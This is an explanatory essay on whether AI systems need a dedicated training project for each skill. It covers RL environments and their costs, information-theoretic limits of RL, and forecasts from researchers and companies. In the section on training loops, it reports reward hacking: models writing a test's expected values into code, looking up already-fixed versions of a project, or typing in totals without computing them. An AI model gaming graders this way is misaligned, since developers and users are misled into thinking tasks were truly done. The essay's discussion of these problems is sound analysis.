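# Do AI systems need a dedicated training project for each skill, or does general training supply it?

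## Two ways an AI system comes to do a new task

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, come to do new tasks in two ways. The first is a dedicated training loop, in which a developer picks a skill, gathers examples of it, writes practice tasks and a method of grading them, trains the model on all this, tests the result, and repeats the process until the scores are good enough. In the second, nobody prepares anything for that particular skill, and the model relies on its general training and whatever it can pick up from the instructions and documents it is given.

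Most of what current models do draws on both dedicated and general training. Researchers disagree about the proportions, and they disagree more about the future. They differ on who or what makes a system competent at a new task, and on how much work that takes. Human engineers, other AI systems, or the system itself might do this work, the last while doing the job. It might take a team a year, or it might take an afternoon of reading.

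### One skill through the stages of training

Building a financial model in a spreadsheet is a convenient example because AI companies train for it deliberately and office workers also learn it on the job. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gave the systems in its Excel benchmark a written description of a business situation and a set of source files. Each system had to produce a complete, formatted workbook, with tabs and formulas, containing a forecast of a company's performance, its financial statements, and an estimate of what the company or a deal is worth. Junior investment bankers do this for a living, and Fortune (2025) reports that they work more than 80 hours a week.

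Pre-training comes first and takes the most data. The developer runs text through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). According to *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), this gives the model linguistic fluency and broad knowledge of the world. An older rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing power called for roughly 20 tokens per parameter (roughly one weight). Recent production systems use hundreds to thousands, as *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, because the extra training produces a model that is cheaper to run. The training text includes accounting textbooks, annual reports and forum answers about Excel formulas. So although nobody set out to teach it finance, a pre-trained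 model can explain a discounted cash flow valuation (pricing a business by the cash it should produce in future years), which is much easier than building the workbook for one.

Mid-training comes next, using less data than pre-training and more than the final stages. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening chosen capabilities, such as mathematics, coding and the handling of long inputs, without losing the general ones. Developers typically blend specialised material with ordinary pre-training text. For the spreadsheet skill, that could mean adding many real workbooks and worked valuations. The term lacks a standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024.

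In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks instead of imitating text. It makes many attempts, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and training changes the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. When a program can check the result, such as by running tests on code, the method is called RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR). AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called RLVR the major new training stage of 2025. He observed that models trained this way on mathematics and code puzzles learn to break problems into intermediate steps, which looks to people like reasoning.

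An RL environment for financial modelling would contain a spreadsheet program, a folder of company documents, a set of assignments and a grader. The grader could check that the balance sheet balances and that revenue moves when someone alters the growth assumption. Whether the growth assumption was sensible in the first place is harder to check by program. Somebody has to build all this, and Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes an entire supply chain of companies that do, with Excel financial models among their subjects. (Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, files these environments under "mid-training", which shows how loose the word is.)

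In-context learning involves no training, because the model's weights do not change. For example, a user puts a bank's template, last year's financial model of a similar deal and a manager's comments into the AI model's input, and the AI model follows them. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described an early and very simple case. Developers typed in a list of house prices and floor areas, and the language model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line through data it had never seen. A model retains what it learns this way only while the material stays in the input.

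Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment. A system that had it would build better models for a bank in its sixth month there than in its first, because it would have learned the bank's conventions and learned from its own mistakes. The system could improve through updates to its weights, or through notes that it writes and reloads while the weights stay fixed. In December 2025, Patel thought that no robust and efficient method for this existed, and that people underrated how much of an ordinary job consists of company-specific knowledge.

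Whether a model counts as competent depends heavily on the test. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it wrote that it had put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents, and reported a score of 87.3% on its internal set of junior-banker modelling tasks, against 68.4% for GPT-5.2. The Decoder reported that bankers who reviewed GPT-5.4's work for a different benchmark judged 16% of the outputs a useful starting point and none fit to submit unchanged. Another model in that trial, Claude Opus 4.6, produced polished workbooks in which most of the key numbers were typed in as fixed values, so nobody could use them to try out a different scenario. Newer models have raised the scores, at least where graders give credit for partly correct work. On Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*, a commercial ranking, Gemini 3.7 Flash reaches 77.1% and Claude Opus 5.5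 73.7%. These tests differ too much to compare their scores directly, and none of them separates the effect of deliberate spreadsheet training from that of a generally better model, which is the question in dispute.

### Who does the work

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, imagines that someone wants AI to work in a new area, such as a particular industrial design workflow. Economists, and others who see AI as a normal technology, expect people to do a lot of research and development to adapt the AI and integrate it into the workflow. Researchers who expect today's language models to grow into artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) agree that this is true today, but think AI systems will eventually do this work without human labour.

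Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this doesn't go far enough. He thinks neither humans nor machines will need to run a dedicated training project for each skill. Eight billion people share more or less one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can just figure it out. He expects copies of a future AI design to be able to do the same.

Byrnes's other example is robotics. In his sketch, the economists say people must invent good robotics algorithms, and the language-model researchers say future AI systems will invent them. Byrnes says a sufficiently powerful future AI will already *be* a good robotics algorithm. A person at the controls of an unfamiliar remotely operated robot improves rapidly within a few hours, without anyone having to run a research project first.

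Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, with a learning algorithm closer to the brain's, to learn in this way. He does not believe that language models ever will. He thinks they lack a simple core of intelligence, and that their developers make up for it with "scale" (computing power) and "schlep" (the tedious labour of research and development).

That leaves out the possibility, which many people at AI companies take seriously, that enough broad training of the present kind will make most task-by-task work unnecessary, without a new kind of learner. Patel asked Amodei why companies build environments to teach models Slack or a particular programming interface if models are going to learn on the fly. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, replied that the aim of gathering many RL tasks is to get the model to generalise to tasks outside the collection, not to cover every skill. Developers earlier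 gathered many kinds of text for the same reason. If he is right, a developer could leave the spreadsheet environment out of a broad enough collection and still get a model that builds decent workbooks. An outsider who sees a company buy such an environment can't tell whether it is meant to teach that skill or to broaden the collection.

### Ngo's and Chollet's distinctions

*AGI Safety from First Principles*, a 2020 report by AI researcher Richard Ngo, contrasts two approaches to building capable AI. The task-based approach optimises a system specifically for each task. Ngo compares it to electricity, a powerful, general technology that engineers still had to apply to each use separately. The generalisation-based approach produces systems that can do new tasks with little or no task-specific training, by drawing on experience of other tasks. His example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language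 model that learned to predict the next word and then achieved the best results at the time on several other language tasks without further training for them.

Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well wherever people can collect plenty of data. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars before the other approach did, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He doubted that it would produce a good chief executive, because the job depends on too much of the outside world to simulate and there are too few chief executives to supply the data. A system that could run a company would, in his view, have to learn useful cognitive skills on other, data-rich tasks and apply them to the job. People do much the same, since neither evolution nor childhood includes practice at running companies.

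He also warned that the contrast is a matter of degree, because the boundaries of a "task" are partly arbitrary. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained by playing against itself and then played human opponents with different styles, which could count as one task or two. Similarly, if a model has practised spreadsheet work on leveraged buyouts (takeovers financed largely by debt), valuing a merger could count as new or familiar, depending on how broadly the task is defined.

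A year earlier, François Chollet, then at Google, drew a related distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) between having a skill and acquiring skills efficiently. He argued that AI research measured the first and mistook it for the second. Developers can reach almost any level of skill on a task by building in knowledge of it or supplying more training data, without necessarily making the system better at the next task. Chollet gives the hypothetical example of a lookup table that stores game situations, each with a good move, and answers a new situation with the move stored for the most similar old one. Given unlimited data, the table could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else. His real-life example was OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. After 45,000 years of play, it beat top professionals, but ordinary players found reliable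 ways to beat it within days of its being opened to the public.

Chollet's formal definition separates the learner from what it produces. During training, an "intelligent system" generates a "skill program", the program responds to a situation, the task returns a score and some feedback, and the system updates itself. In the evaluation, the final skill program runs on new situations without the system and without further changes, and its average score is its skill. Intelligence is how efficiently the system turns its starting knowledge and experience into skill across a range of tasks, adjusted for how much generalisation those tasks require. Two models might build equally good workbooks, one after thousands of graded attempts and the other after reading a single template. They would have the same skill, but Chollet's measure would give them very different scores for intelligence.

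Critics can fairly ask whether anyone has measured this efficiency in general. Chollet proposed a set of abstract visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than efficiency in general. The distinction itself still holds, because it doesn't depend on ARC.

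Chollet calls generalisation "system-centric" when a system handles situations it has not met before, and "developer-aware" when its developer hasn't met or prepared for them either. If a developer builds an environment full of merger models and the trained system then handles a merger it has never seen, the generalisation is only system-centric, because the developer anticipated mergers. Chollet adds that the two notions coincide if the developer is counted as part of the system. An AI company as a whole is rather good at acquiring skills if it can produce a good training loop for any skill on request, even if the model it ships is not. If AI systems took over the staff's share of that work, as the language-model researchers in Byrnes's sketch expect, the model and training operation together could learn new tasks without human help, even if each model alone remained a poor learner.

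### What systems need now, what they will need, and what difference it makes

People who argue about training loops are often answering different questions, one of which concerns today's systems. For these, the behaviour of AI companies suggests that particular skills take deliberate work. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, says that improvement increasingly comes from refining models for specific tasks after their main training. But a company may build a spreadsheet environment for a skill its model could have learned unaided, because teaching the skill once and copying the result to every user costs less than having each copy learn it separately. Patel, who doubts that current models can learn on the job, grants this for common tools such as browsers and terminals. To find out what a model needs, someone has to train it with and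 without the dedicated material and compare the results.

Byrnes can agree with the economists about nearly everything a company must do to put a language model to work this year and still reject their forecast for later systems, because he expects a different kind of learner to arrive. Evidence about current models therefore tests his forecast only indirectly. It is much more relevant to Amodei's expectation, which concerns today's training methods applied more broadly.

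Answering both questions would still not settle how much the difference matters for speed. If, to use invented numbers, 10,000 skills were worth automating and each took one team a month, a single team would need more than 800 years. A thousand teams working in parallel would finish in ten months, and sooner if AI systems cut the month to a day. So automation could still be fast even if every skill needs its own project. It would be slow if there are far more skills than there appear to be, because each company and each desk has its own, or if nobody, human or machine, can build the training loop for some valuable skills, as in Ngo's example of the chief executive.

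## The view that skills must be engineered one by one

Some researchers think that most of what makes current models useful comes from dedicated training loops, and that new skills will continue to need them. An industry now does this work. Chris Barber and JS Denain (2026), writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them, and concluded that creating tasks and environments had become a key bottleneck in improving models.

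### One turn of the loop

A start-up founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies choose to train skills that are valuable and easy to measure, and that office work is both. Mathematics and coding came first, but by early 2026 demand was growing for training on tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

Engineers first build the simulated software, in this case a copy of Excel whose formulas and menus behave as they should. They usually package it to run thousands of copies at once in a data centre. A layer of code around the copy turns the model's output, such as an instruction to click at a certain point, into an action and sends back the result. Bad copies are common. A researcher at one AI company complained to Barber and Denain that people have an AI system throw together buggy website clones that are useless for training.

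The tasks come next, and each has an instruction and a grader. The instruction might be to make a pivot table showing revenue by region, and the grader might compare the result with a reference solution. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that finance professionals write the finance tasks, doctors the medical ones and lawyers the legal ones. (This Patel writes for the research firm SemiAnalysis and is not the podcaster.) When a task has no single right answer, the specialists write a marking scheme, which another model can apply.

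Developers can automate much of this for coding. Kourabi and Patel describe a public collection, SWE-rebench, that starts from 450,000 pull requests, which are changes programmers proposed to real projects. A language model writes instructions for installing each project, and a program runs the project's tests before and after the programmer's fix. A task qualifies only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and the fix breaks nothing that worked before. After all the filtering, 21,336 tasks remain, less than 5% of the number of pull requests. Old workbooks rarely come with tests, so people have to do more of the work for spreadsheets.

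Then the training starts. Say the model tries the pivot table eight times from the same starting point and passes twice, with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each score with the group's average, here 2/8 = 0.25. In its standard form it then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433:

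- each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Researchers call these numbers advantages. The update adjusts the weights slightly to make tokens in the two passing attempts more likely and tokens in the six failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Each success therefore counts three times as much as each failure. The calculation doesn't identify which steps mattered, so if a passing attempt included a pointless detour through the wrong tab, the update makes that detour more likely too. Such accidents average out only over many attempts.

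If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore have to tune difficulty carefully. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2.5%, a group of eight attempts has no successes about 82% of the time, and a group of 64 has none about 20% of the time, so hard tasks take a lot of computing power. Developers also want a spread of difficulty, because tasks that the model never solves at first become learnable once it has improved on easier ones. One interviewee suggested dropping a task when the pass rate reaches about 70%.

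Someone also has to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, said in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, that models will write a test's expected values straight into their code if they can figure out what it checks. Other models have looked up later versions of a project, in which a human had already fixed the bug. A model could cheat on the pivot table by typing in the totals instead of calculating them. Engineers tighten the grader, run the training again and look for the next trick. A founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". Then the developer moves on to harder tasks or another skill. Developers can also use recordings of the attempts in the mid-training of later models.

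### What a loop costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software engineering task could cost $20,000. According to Kourabi and Patel, a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A good copy of a more complicated product, such as Slack, can cost around $300,000, and exclusive rights cost four or five times the normal price. Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments, estimates that training on a single task takes about $2,400 of computing power. That estimate makes it seem unwise to skimp on the task itself, but Mechanize benefits from this conclusion because it sells expensive tasks.

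A $300,000 spreadsheet program and 500 tasks, each costing $1,000 plus $2,400 of computing, come to $2 million. At $2 million each, the 10,000 skills in the earlier invented example would cost roughly $20 billion. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026 alone, so a large AI company could plausibly pay for a very long list of skills.

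Finding competent people may be harder than finding the money. Several interviewees said that quality falls as production grows. They said that experts are fairly easy to hire but difficult to manage, and that it is also difficult to make sure they don't hand in a language model's work as their own.

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor have joined them, and the AI companies build environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reported that Mechanize was offering engineers salaries of up to $500,000.

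Total spending is uncertain. The most widely repeated figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. An investor's estimate in Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three to five times into 2026, which would still be under half a billion. ForkLog, a news site, reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030.

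AI companies spend heavily on training environments, which shows that they find them useful, but many of the people who say each skill needs its own environment sell them. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer well to other capabilities. That may be true, but sellers of other tasks have a financial interest in the claim.

Kourabi and Patel, who are analysts and not sellers, say the better slides and spreadsheets that companies advertise are "directly downstream of additional RL training". Their best evidence is that OpenAI, by their account, built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later training. This is good evidence that later training can improve a model a great deal, but much weaker evidence that each skill needed its own training loop, because training on a wide mixture of tasks might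 have improved all the skills together, as Amodei hopes it will.

### How much a model can learn from one attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason, independent of anyone's business interests, to expect narrow results from RL. He compares how much information pre-training and RL offer a model per token it processes.

Pre-training supplies a correct answer for every token. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Taking into account how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and the preceding text reduces it further. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it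 trained on about 10¹³ tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens also gives 3 bits per token.

In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, each attempt yields at most one bit of information. On a mathematics competition, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 12,000 tokens per problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. At those lengths, an attempt yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens, which would yield at most a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the move to RL has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

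A grader gives a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time, because otherwise the result is more predictable. In the pivot-table example, a quarter of attempts pass, so each score gives about 0.81 bits. If each attempt took 20,000 tokens, the group of eight attempts would use 160,000 tokens and yield about 6.5 bits. The same number of tokens in pre-training, at 3 bits each, would yield 480,000 bits.

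Ord suspects that relying more on RL makes models' abilities narrower. RL has a long record of producing superhuman specialists. DeepMind hoped that an agent trained on one Atari game would use what it had learned on others, but training on one game usually made learning the next harder. One of its board-game programs could beat anyone at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pre-training, by contrast, taught models thousands of things that nobody had specifically asked for, such as fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics, so a better score on one test was a sign of improvement on many others. As RL takes up more of training, Ord expects models to gain few abilities beyond those developers train for.

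Ord acknowledges that the value of information matters as well as the amount. Much of the information in pre-training data is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, but it is almost always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded. A single bit can be very useful if the model already knows several ways to build a pivot table and only has to learn which one works. Douglas said on Patel's podcast that older game-playing systems spent a long time learning nothing useful before they earned their first rewards, whereas a language model can solve some of the tasks from the start. Graders can also give partial credit, which raises the limit above one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way.

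This is a good answer to anyone who thinks RL is too inefficient to achieve much. It answers Ord's suspicion about breadth less well, because counting bits can't show how widely each one applies. A very valuable bit learned from a pivot-table task may help only with pivot tables, or it may also reinforce a habit that helps everywhere, such as checking one's own work.

### Data progress and expert systems

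Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which in practice means whatever computing power doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the second category includes better data, so its name is somewhat misleading. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) says he thinks a large fraction of this progress comes from data that developers have aligned with the particular tasks they care about or, as he cynically puts it, with the tests.

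Millidge's main example compares two openly available models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. He says that their architecture and training setup are practically identical, but that Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 trained mostly on random web pages, some of which contained mathematics and code, while Qwen3 trained on huge quantities of artificial mathematics problems, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares them to two children of equal aptitude taking an exam for which only one has been prepared. He adds that Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008.

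Millidge sees this as a return to expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s. Engineers built those programs by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as explicit rules. Today companies pay people with doctorates and medical degrees to write out examples of their reasoning, build practice copies of Airbnb and Amazon, and train models on the results. Millidge thinks that if models need this much help, they "still lack the critical core of learning" that an AGI would have. This moved him slightly towards expecting AGI later. He thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

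The comparison goes too far in one respect. An expert system could apply only the rules its engineers had written, but a model trained on examples can handle at least some cases the examples don't cover. People disagree about how far beyond the examples it can go.

Millidge admits that his case rests on his experience in the field and is "theoretically just vibes". He proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with computing power held fixed, to see where the gains come from. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small experiment of this kind, using public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget tested, better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The models were tiny and were scored mostly on easy multiple-choice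 questions. According to the write-up, the main contribution of better designs may also have been to make much larger training runs possible, which an experiment this small can't detect.

The result supports Millidge's claim about data, at least on a small scale. But most of the newer datasets were better selections of ordinary web pages. Artificial data, examples written by experts and RL environments are what remind Millidge of expert systems, and the experiment left them out. So data can drive progress without anyone engineering skills one at a time.

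### The ladder of generality

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on the history of technology to argue that AI will transform society over decades, roughly as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and spreading those products through society. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, illustrates this with a language model. Creating the model is invention, using it in a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

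Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do a new task. Programmable computers removed the need to build a new machine for each task. With machine learning, programmers no longer had to work out the rules for a task, though they still had to collect examples. Pre-trained language models reduced the need for examples. One can imagine a top rung, where a system does every task without further training or setup.

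Narayanan and Kapoor see no such trend in consequential work that developers can't easily simulate and where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better driving allowed tests in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. But this process took more than two decades, because safety concerns limited how much each round of testing could expand on the last.

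They also emphasise reliability. In a set of slides, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model don't reveal whether a product built on it is useful. A spreadsheet system that gets nine workbooks in ten right is of limited use to a bank that can't tell which one is wrong. The Berkman Klein Center (February 2026) described a paper, whose coauthors include Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

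This argument is about more than training, so it could hold even if evidence refuted Millidge's. Even if a model learned all of accounting from its general training, a bank would still have to connect it to the right files, decide what it may change and test it on real cases. But the need for this work isn't evidence that the model needs more training. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect AI to spread slowly through high-stakes work, but those reasons don't establish that skills need separate training projects.

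### Any skill, but not every skill

Automation need not be slow even if each skill needs its own training. On his podcast in May 2025, Patel asked Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken whether models would need a bespoke environment for every skill, which would mean "a decade of grinding". Douglas treated this as a question of cost. A developer can pay people to break a skill into steps and reward each one, or it can spend the money on computing power and let the model keep trying until it finds something that works, provided the final grader is good enough. At the time, companies were spending far more on computing than on people.

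Bricken then considered a world in which AI progress stalls and models never become generally intelligent. He still expected companies to automate white-collar work within five years, "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed, saying that existing algorithms were sufficient given enough of the right kinds of data, and that collecting it would cost a trivial amount compared with the salaries involved. Both men work for a company that hopes to sell this automation, and they assume that somebody can build a training loop for each task. Their economic argument is still sound for any task that many people do.

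Whether the $2 million spreadsheet project pays for itself depends on how many people do the task. If 1,000 people earning $100,000 a year spend a tenth of their time on it, the task costs their employers $10 million a year, and a model that took it over completely would repay the training cost in under three months. If only five people do it, all at one company, the task costs $50,000 a year and the project would take 40 years to pay for itself. A forum commenter drew the same contrast, writing that frontier models can get good at any particular skill but not at every skill.

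On this view, AI systems would be very good at common, well-paid tasks and unreliable at tasks that nobody had thought worth training them for. Different companies' models would also have different strengths, depending on which skills their developers had paid to train. How much of the economy's work AI systems still couldn't do reliably would depend on how much of it consists of small, local tasks that only a few people do, and on how far the price of a training loop falls.

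## The view that broad enough training produces general skill

A task that five people do at one company will never repay a $2 million training project. But if broad training makes a model generally competent, the model could do that task without a dedicated project. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects this, and the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments, have estimated how much training it might take.

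### Amodei's comparison with GPT-2

Amodei told Patel that he has held much the same view since 2017, when he set it out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He thinks a few basic ingredients matter far more than clever new methods. The seven he listed include the amount of computing power, the length of training, a broad range of data, and a training goal that still works at enormous scale, such as predicting text or succeeding at tasks in RL.

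Amodei's evidence for breadth comes from OpenAI, where he worked when it built its first GPT models. GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words of fiction, much of it fan fiction as he remembers it. When researchers measured how well models predicted other kinds of text, improvement on the fiction didn't carry over well. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and he says generalisation appeared only with this much wider range of text. The model that continued a list of house prices, though not very well, dates from the same period.

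Amodei thinks RL is now going through the same change. Companies started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are adding many other kinds of task. He expects models to generalise more as the range of tasks grows.

Patel raised an objection that he associates with the RL researcher Richard Sutton, which is that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and special environments to learn Excel. Amodei agreed that there is a puzzle, since models read trillions of words and people don't. But he places pre-training and RL somewhere between evolution and what a person learns over a lifetime, because evolution has already connected regions of the human brain to particular inputs and outputs, while a language model starts from random weights. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning, and he thinks long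 inputs could replace much of the experience people gain in a job.

If that is right, needing so much training data doesn't count against models any more than the length of evolution counts against people, and the fair comparison with a new employee is how well a trained model uses the material in front of it. But people evolved the ability to learn Excel before spreadsheets existed, whereas AI companies include spreadsheets in training. So the comparison with evolution may explain why training takes so much data, but not why it should include so many of the tasks that models will later do. Amodei has to explain that with his other claim, that practising many different tasks makes a model able to do new ones.

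### Ten thousand years of practice

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, make a similar comparison with a later model, GPT-3. Before GPT-3, developers got the best results by pre-training a model and then training it further on one specific task. GPT-3 often beat those specialised models when given just a few examples in its input. In June 2025, the three founders thought RL was still at the earlier stage, because companies were training models on narrow tasks in specialised environments and the models' performance fell quickly outside them. The three expected companies to move to thousands of varied environments, which would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

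A few weeks earlier, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, had blamed this narrowness on the data rather than the learning algorithm. They argued that anyone training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980 would have had far too little of it, even with enough computing power, and they thought RL also had too little data.

Their estimate of how much practice RL needs starts from DeepSeek-R1:

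- The model practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break.
- Its RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.
- Spending as much on RL as companies spend on pre-training a leading model would mean about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 1,000 times as many.
- If the number of attempts at each task stays the same, the supply of tasks must also grow 1,000 times, to about 6,000 years of human work.

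Nobody knows how many attempts future training will make at each task, so they give only a likely order of magnitude, 10,000 years. They compare this with the work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game Grand Theft Auto V. But their years count all 24 hours of every day. In working years of 2,000 hours, the 6,000 years become about 25,000, so the requirement looks more like several such projects than one.

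The calculation gives the amount of practice needed to use up a very large RL budget. Nobody had observed models becoming general after that much practice, and the estimate was based on a single model trained on mathematics. Ten thousand years of practice could be more than enough to produce general skill, or far too little.

People can't write that many tasks by hand, just as they couldn't have written all the pre-training text specifically for that purpose. Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training", in which models copy existing software. Each task includes a detailed specification and a working copy of the original program, and the grader checks whether the model's version behaves identically. The researchers suggested starting with small tools for obscure encryption methods and moving on to websites, professional software and games. For example, a model might have to rebuild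 Excel's pivot tables, and the grader would compare its version with Excel's. To copy a program of 10,000 lines, a model would have to follow long instructions exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes, and keep working instead of settling for a version that only looked right.

They acknowledged that good tests take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of anything. They also doubted that replication training would produce good managers, or good planners outside software. In The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Barnett estimates that training agents for every computer-based job could take 10 to 20 years, and the other two say 20 to 30, so they evidently don't expect a "GPT-3 moment" to be enough.

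### How a model could learn to learn

Suppose a program's export command could be in any of ten menus. A model that practises in only one program learns which menu to open and goes straight there, because that is quicker than looking. In an unfamiliar program, that habit works about one time in ten. A model that practises in thousands of programs, seeing each only once or twice, has little chance to memorise where commands are. It succeeds mostly when it reads the menus, tries one, and tries another if the first is wrong. RL therefore strengthens this searching, which also works in programs that developers didn't think to include in training.

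The same reasoning applies to planning, checking a total against its source, undoing a mistake and reading the help page. Training repeatedly reinforces checking one's work because it earns rewards in nearly every environment, whereas knowing where to find one program's export command earns a reward in only one. Researchers call the result meta-learning, or learning to learn. Training changes the weights slowly, over millions of attempts, until the model can learn quickly within a single session while its weights stay fixed. Erdil and colleagues hoped that richer environments would make models good enough at this for companies to put them into real workplaces, where they would learn from their own successes and failures without a special environment or grader.

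A large number of training tasks wouldn't produce general skill unless the tasks also varied. Ten thousand online shops that differ only in their colours would teach a model little beyond where shops put the checkout button. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a June 2026 Mechanize discussion between Niederman, Yang and Erdil, Erdil says a typical training run uses each task only a couple of times, because models learn so little from each example that they need great variety to generalise.

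Training also strengthens bad habits if many environments reward them. Erdil describes coding models that run a ten-minute command, keep only the last ten lines of its output, find that they need more, and run it again. He attributes this to training in which models have limited room for text but are not penalized for waiting. When users forbid the habit, it soon comes back. Some skills, however, stay narrow. His colleague Stephen Yang says models are good at writing browser features that pass a well-known public set of browser tests, presumably because they have trained against those tests. They do much worse on a comparable set for an emulator, a program that imitates a games console.

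The ten-line habit fits the proposed mechanism fairly well, because a pressure common to many environments seems to have produced behaviour that appears almost everywhere. But these are engineers' explanations of what they have seen, and nobody in the discussion had removed the pressure to see whether the habit disappeared. Measuring how far useful habits spread requires controlled experiments that train models on some tasks and test them on others.

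### The missing scaling law

Before companies spent billions on pre-training, a published scaling law showed how errors in predicting text fell as computing power grew over many orders of magnitude. Patel said in February 2026 that reinforcement learning had no publicly known equivalent, and that it wasn't even clear whether it was supposed to teach particular skills or the ability to learn.

Amodei replied that RL shows the same kind of steady improvement. Other companies have published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training, meaning that every tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. If one tenfold increase raised a score from 40% to 55%, the next would raise it to 70%. Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks.

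This is good evidence that RL keeps working as companies spend more on it. It is weaker evidence that RL produces general skill, because in the published results Amodei described, the models were scored on the same kind of contest they had trained on. The scaling laws for pretraining measured error in predicting web text, which covered thousands of subjects from the start. A comparable law for RL would show how performance on tasks a model hasn't trained on changes with the number and variety of tasks it has, and Amodei didn't describe one.

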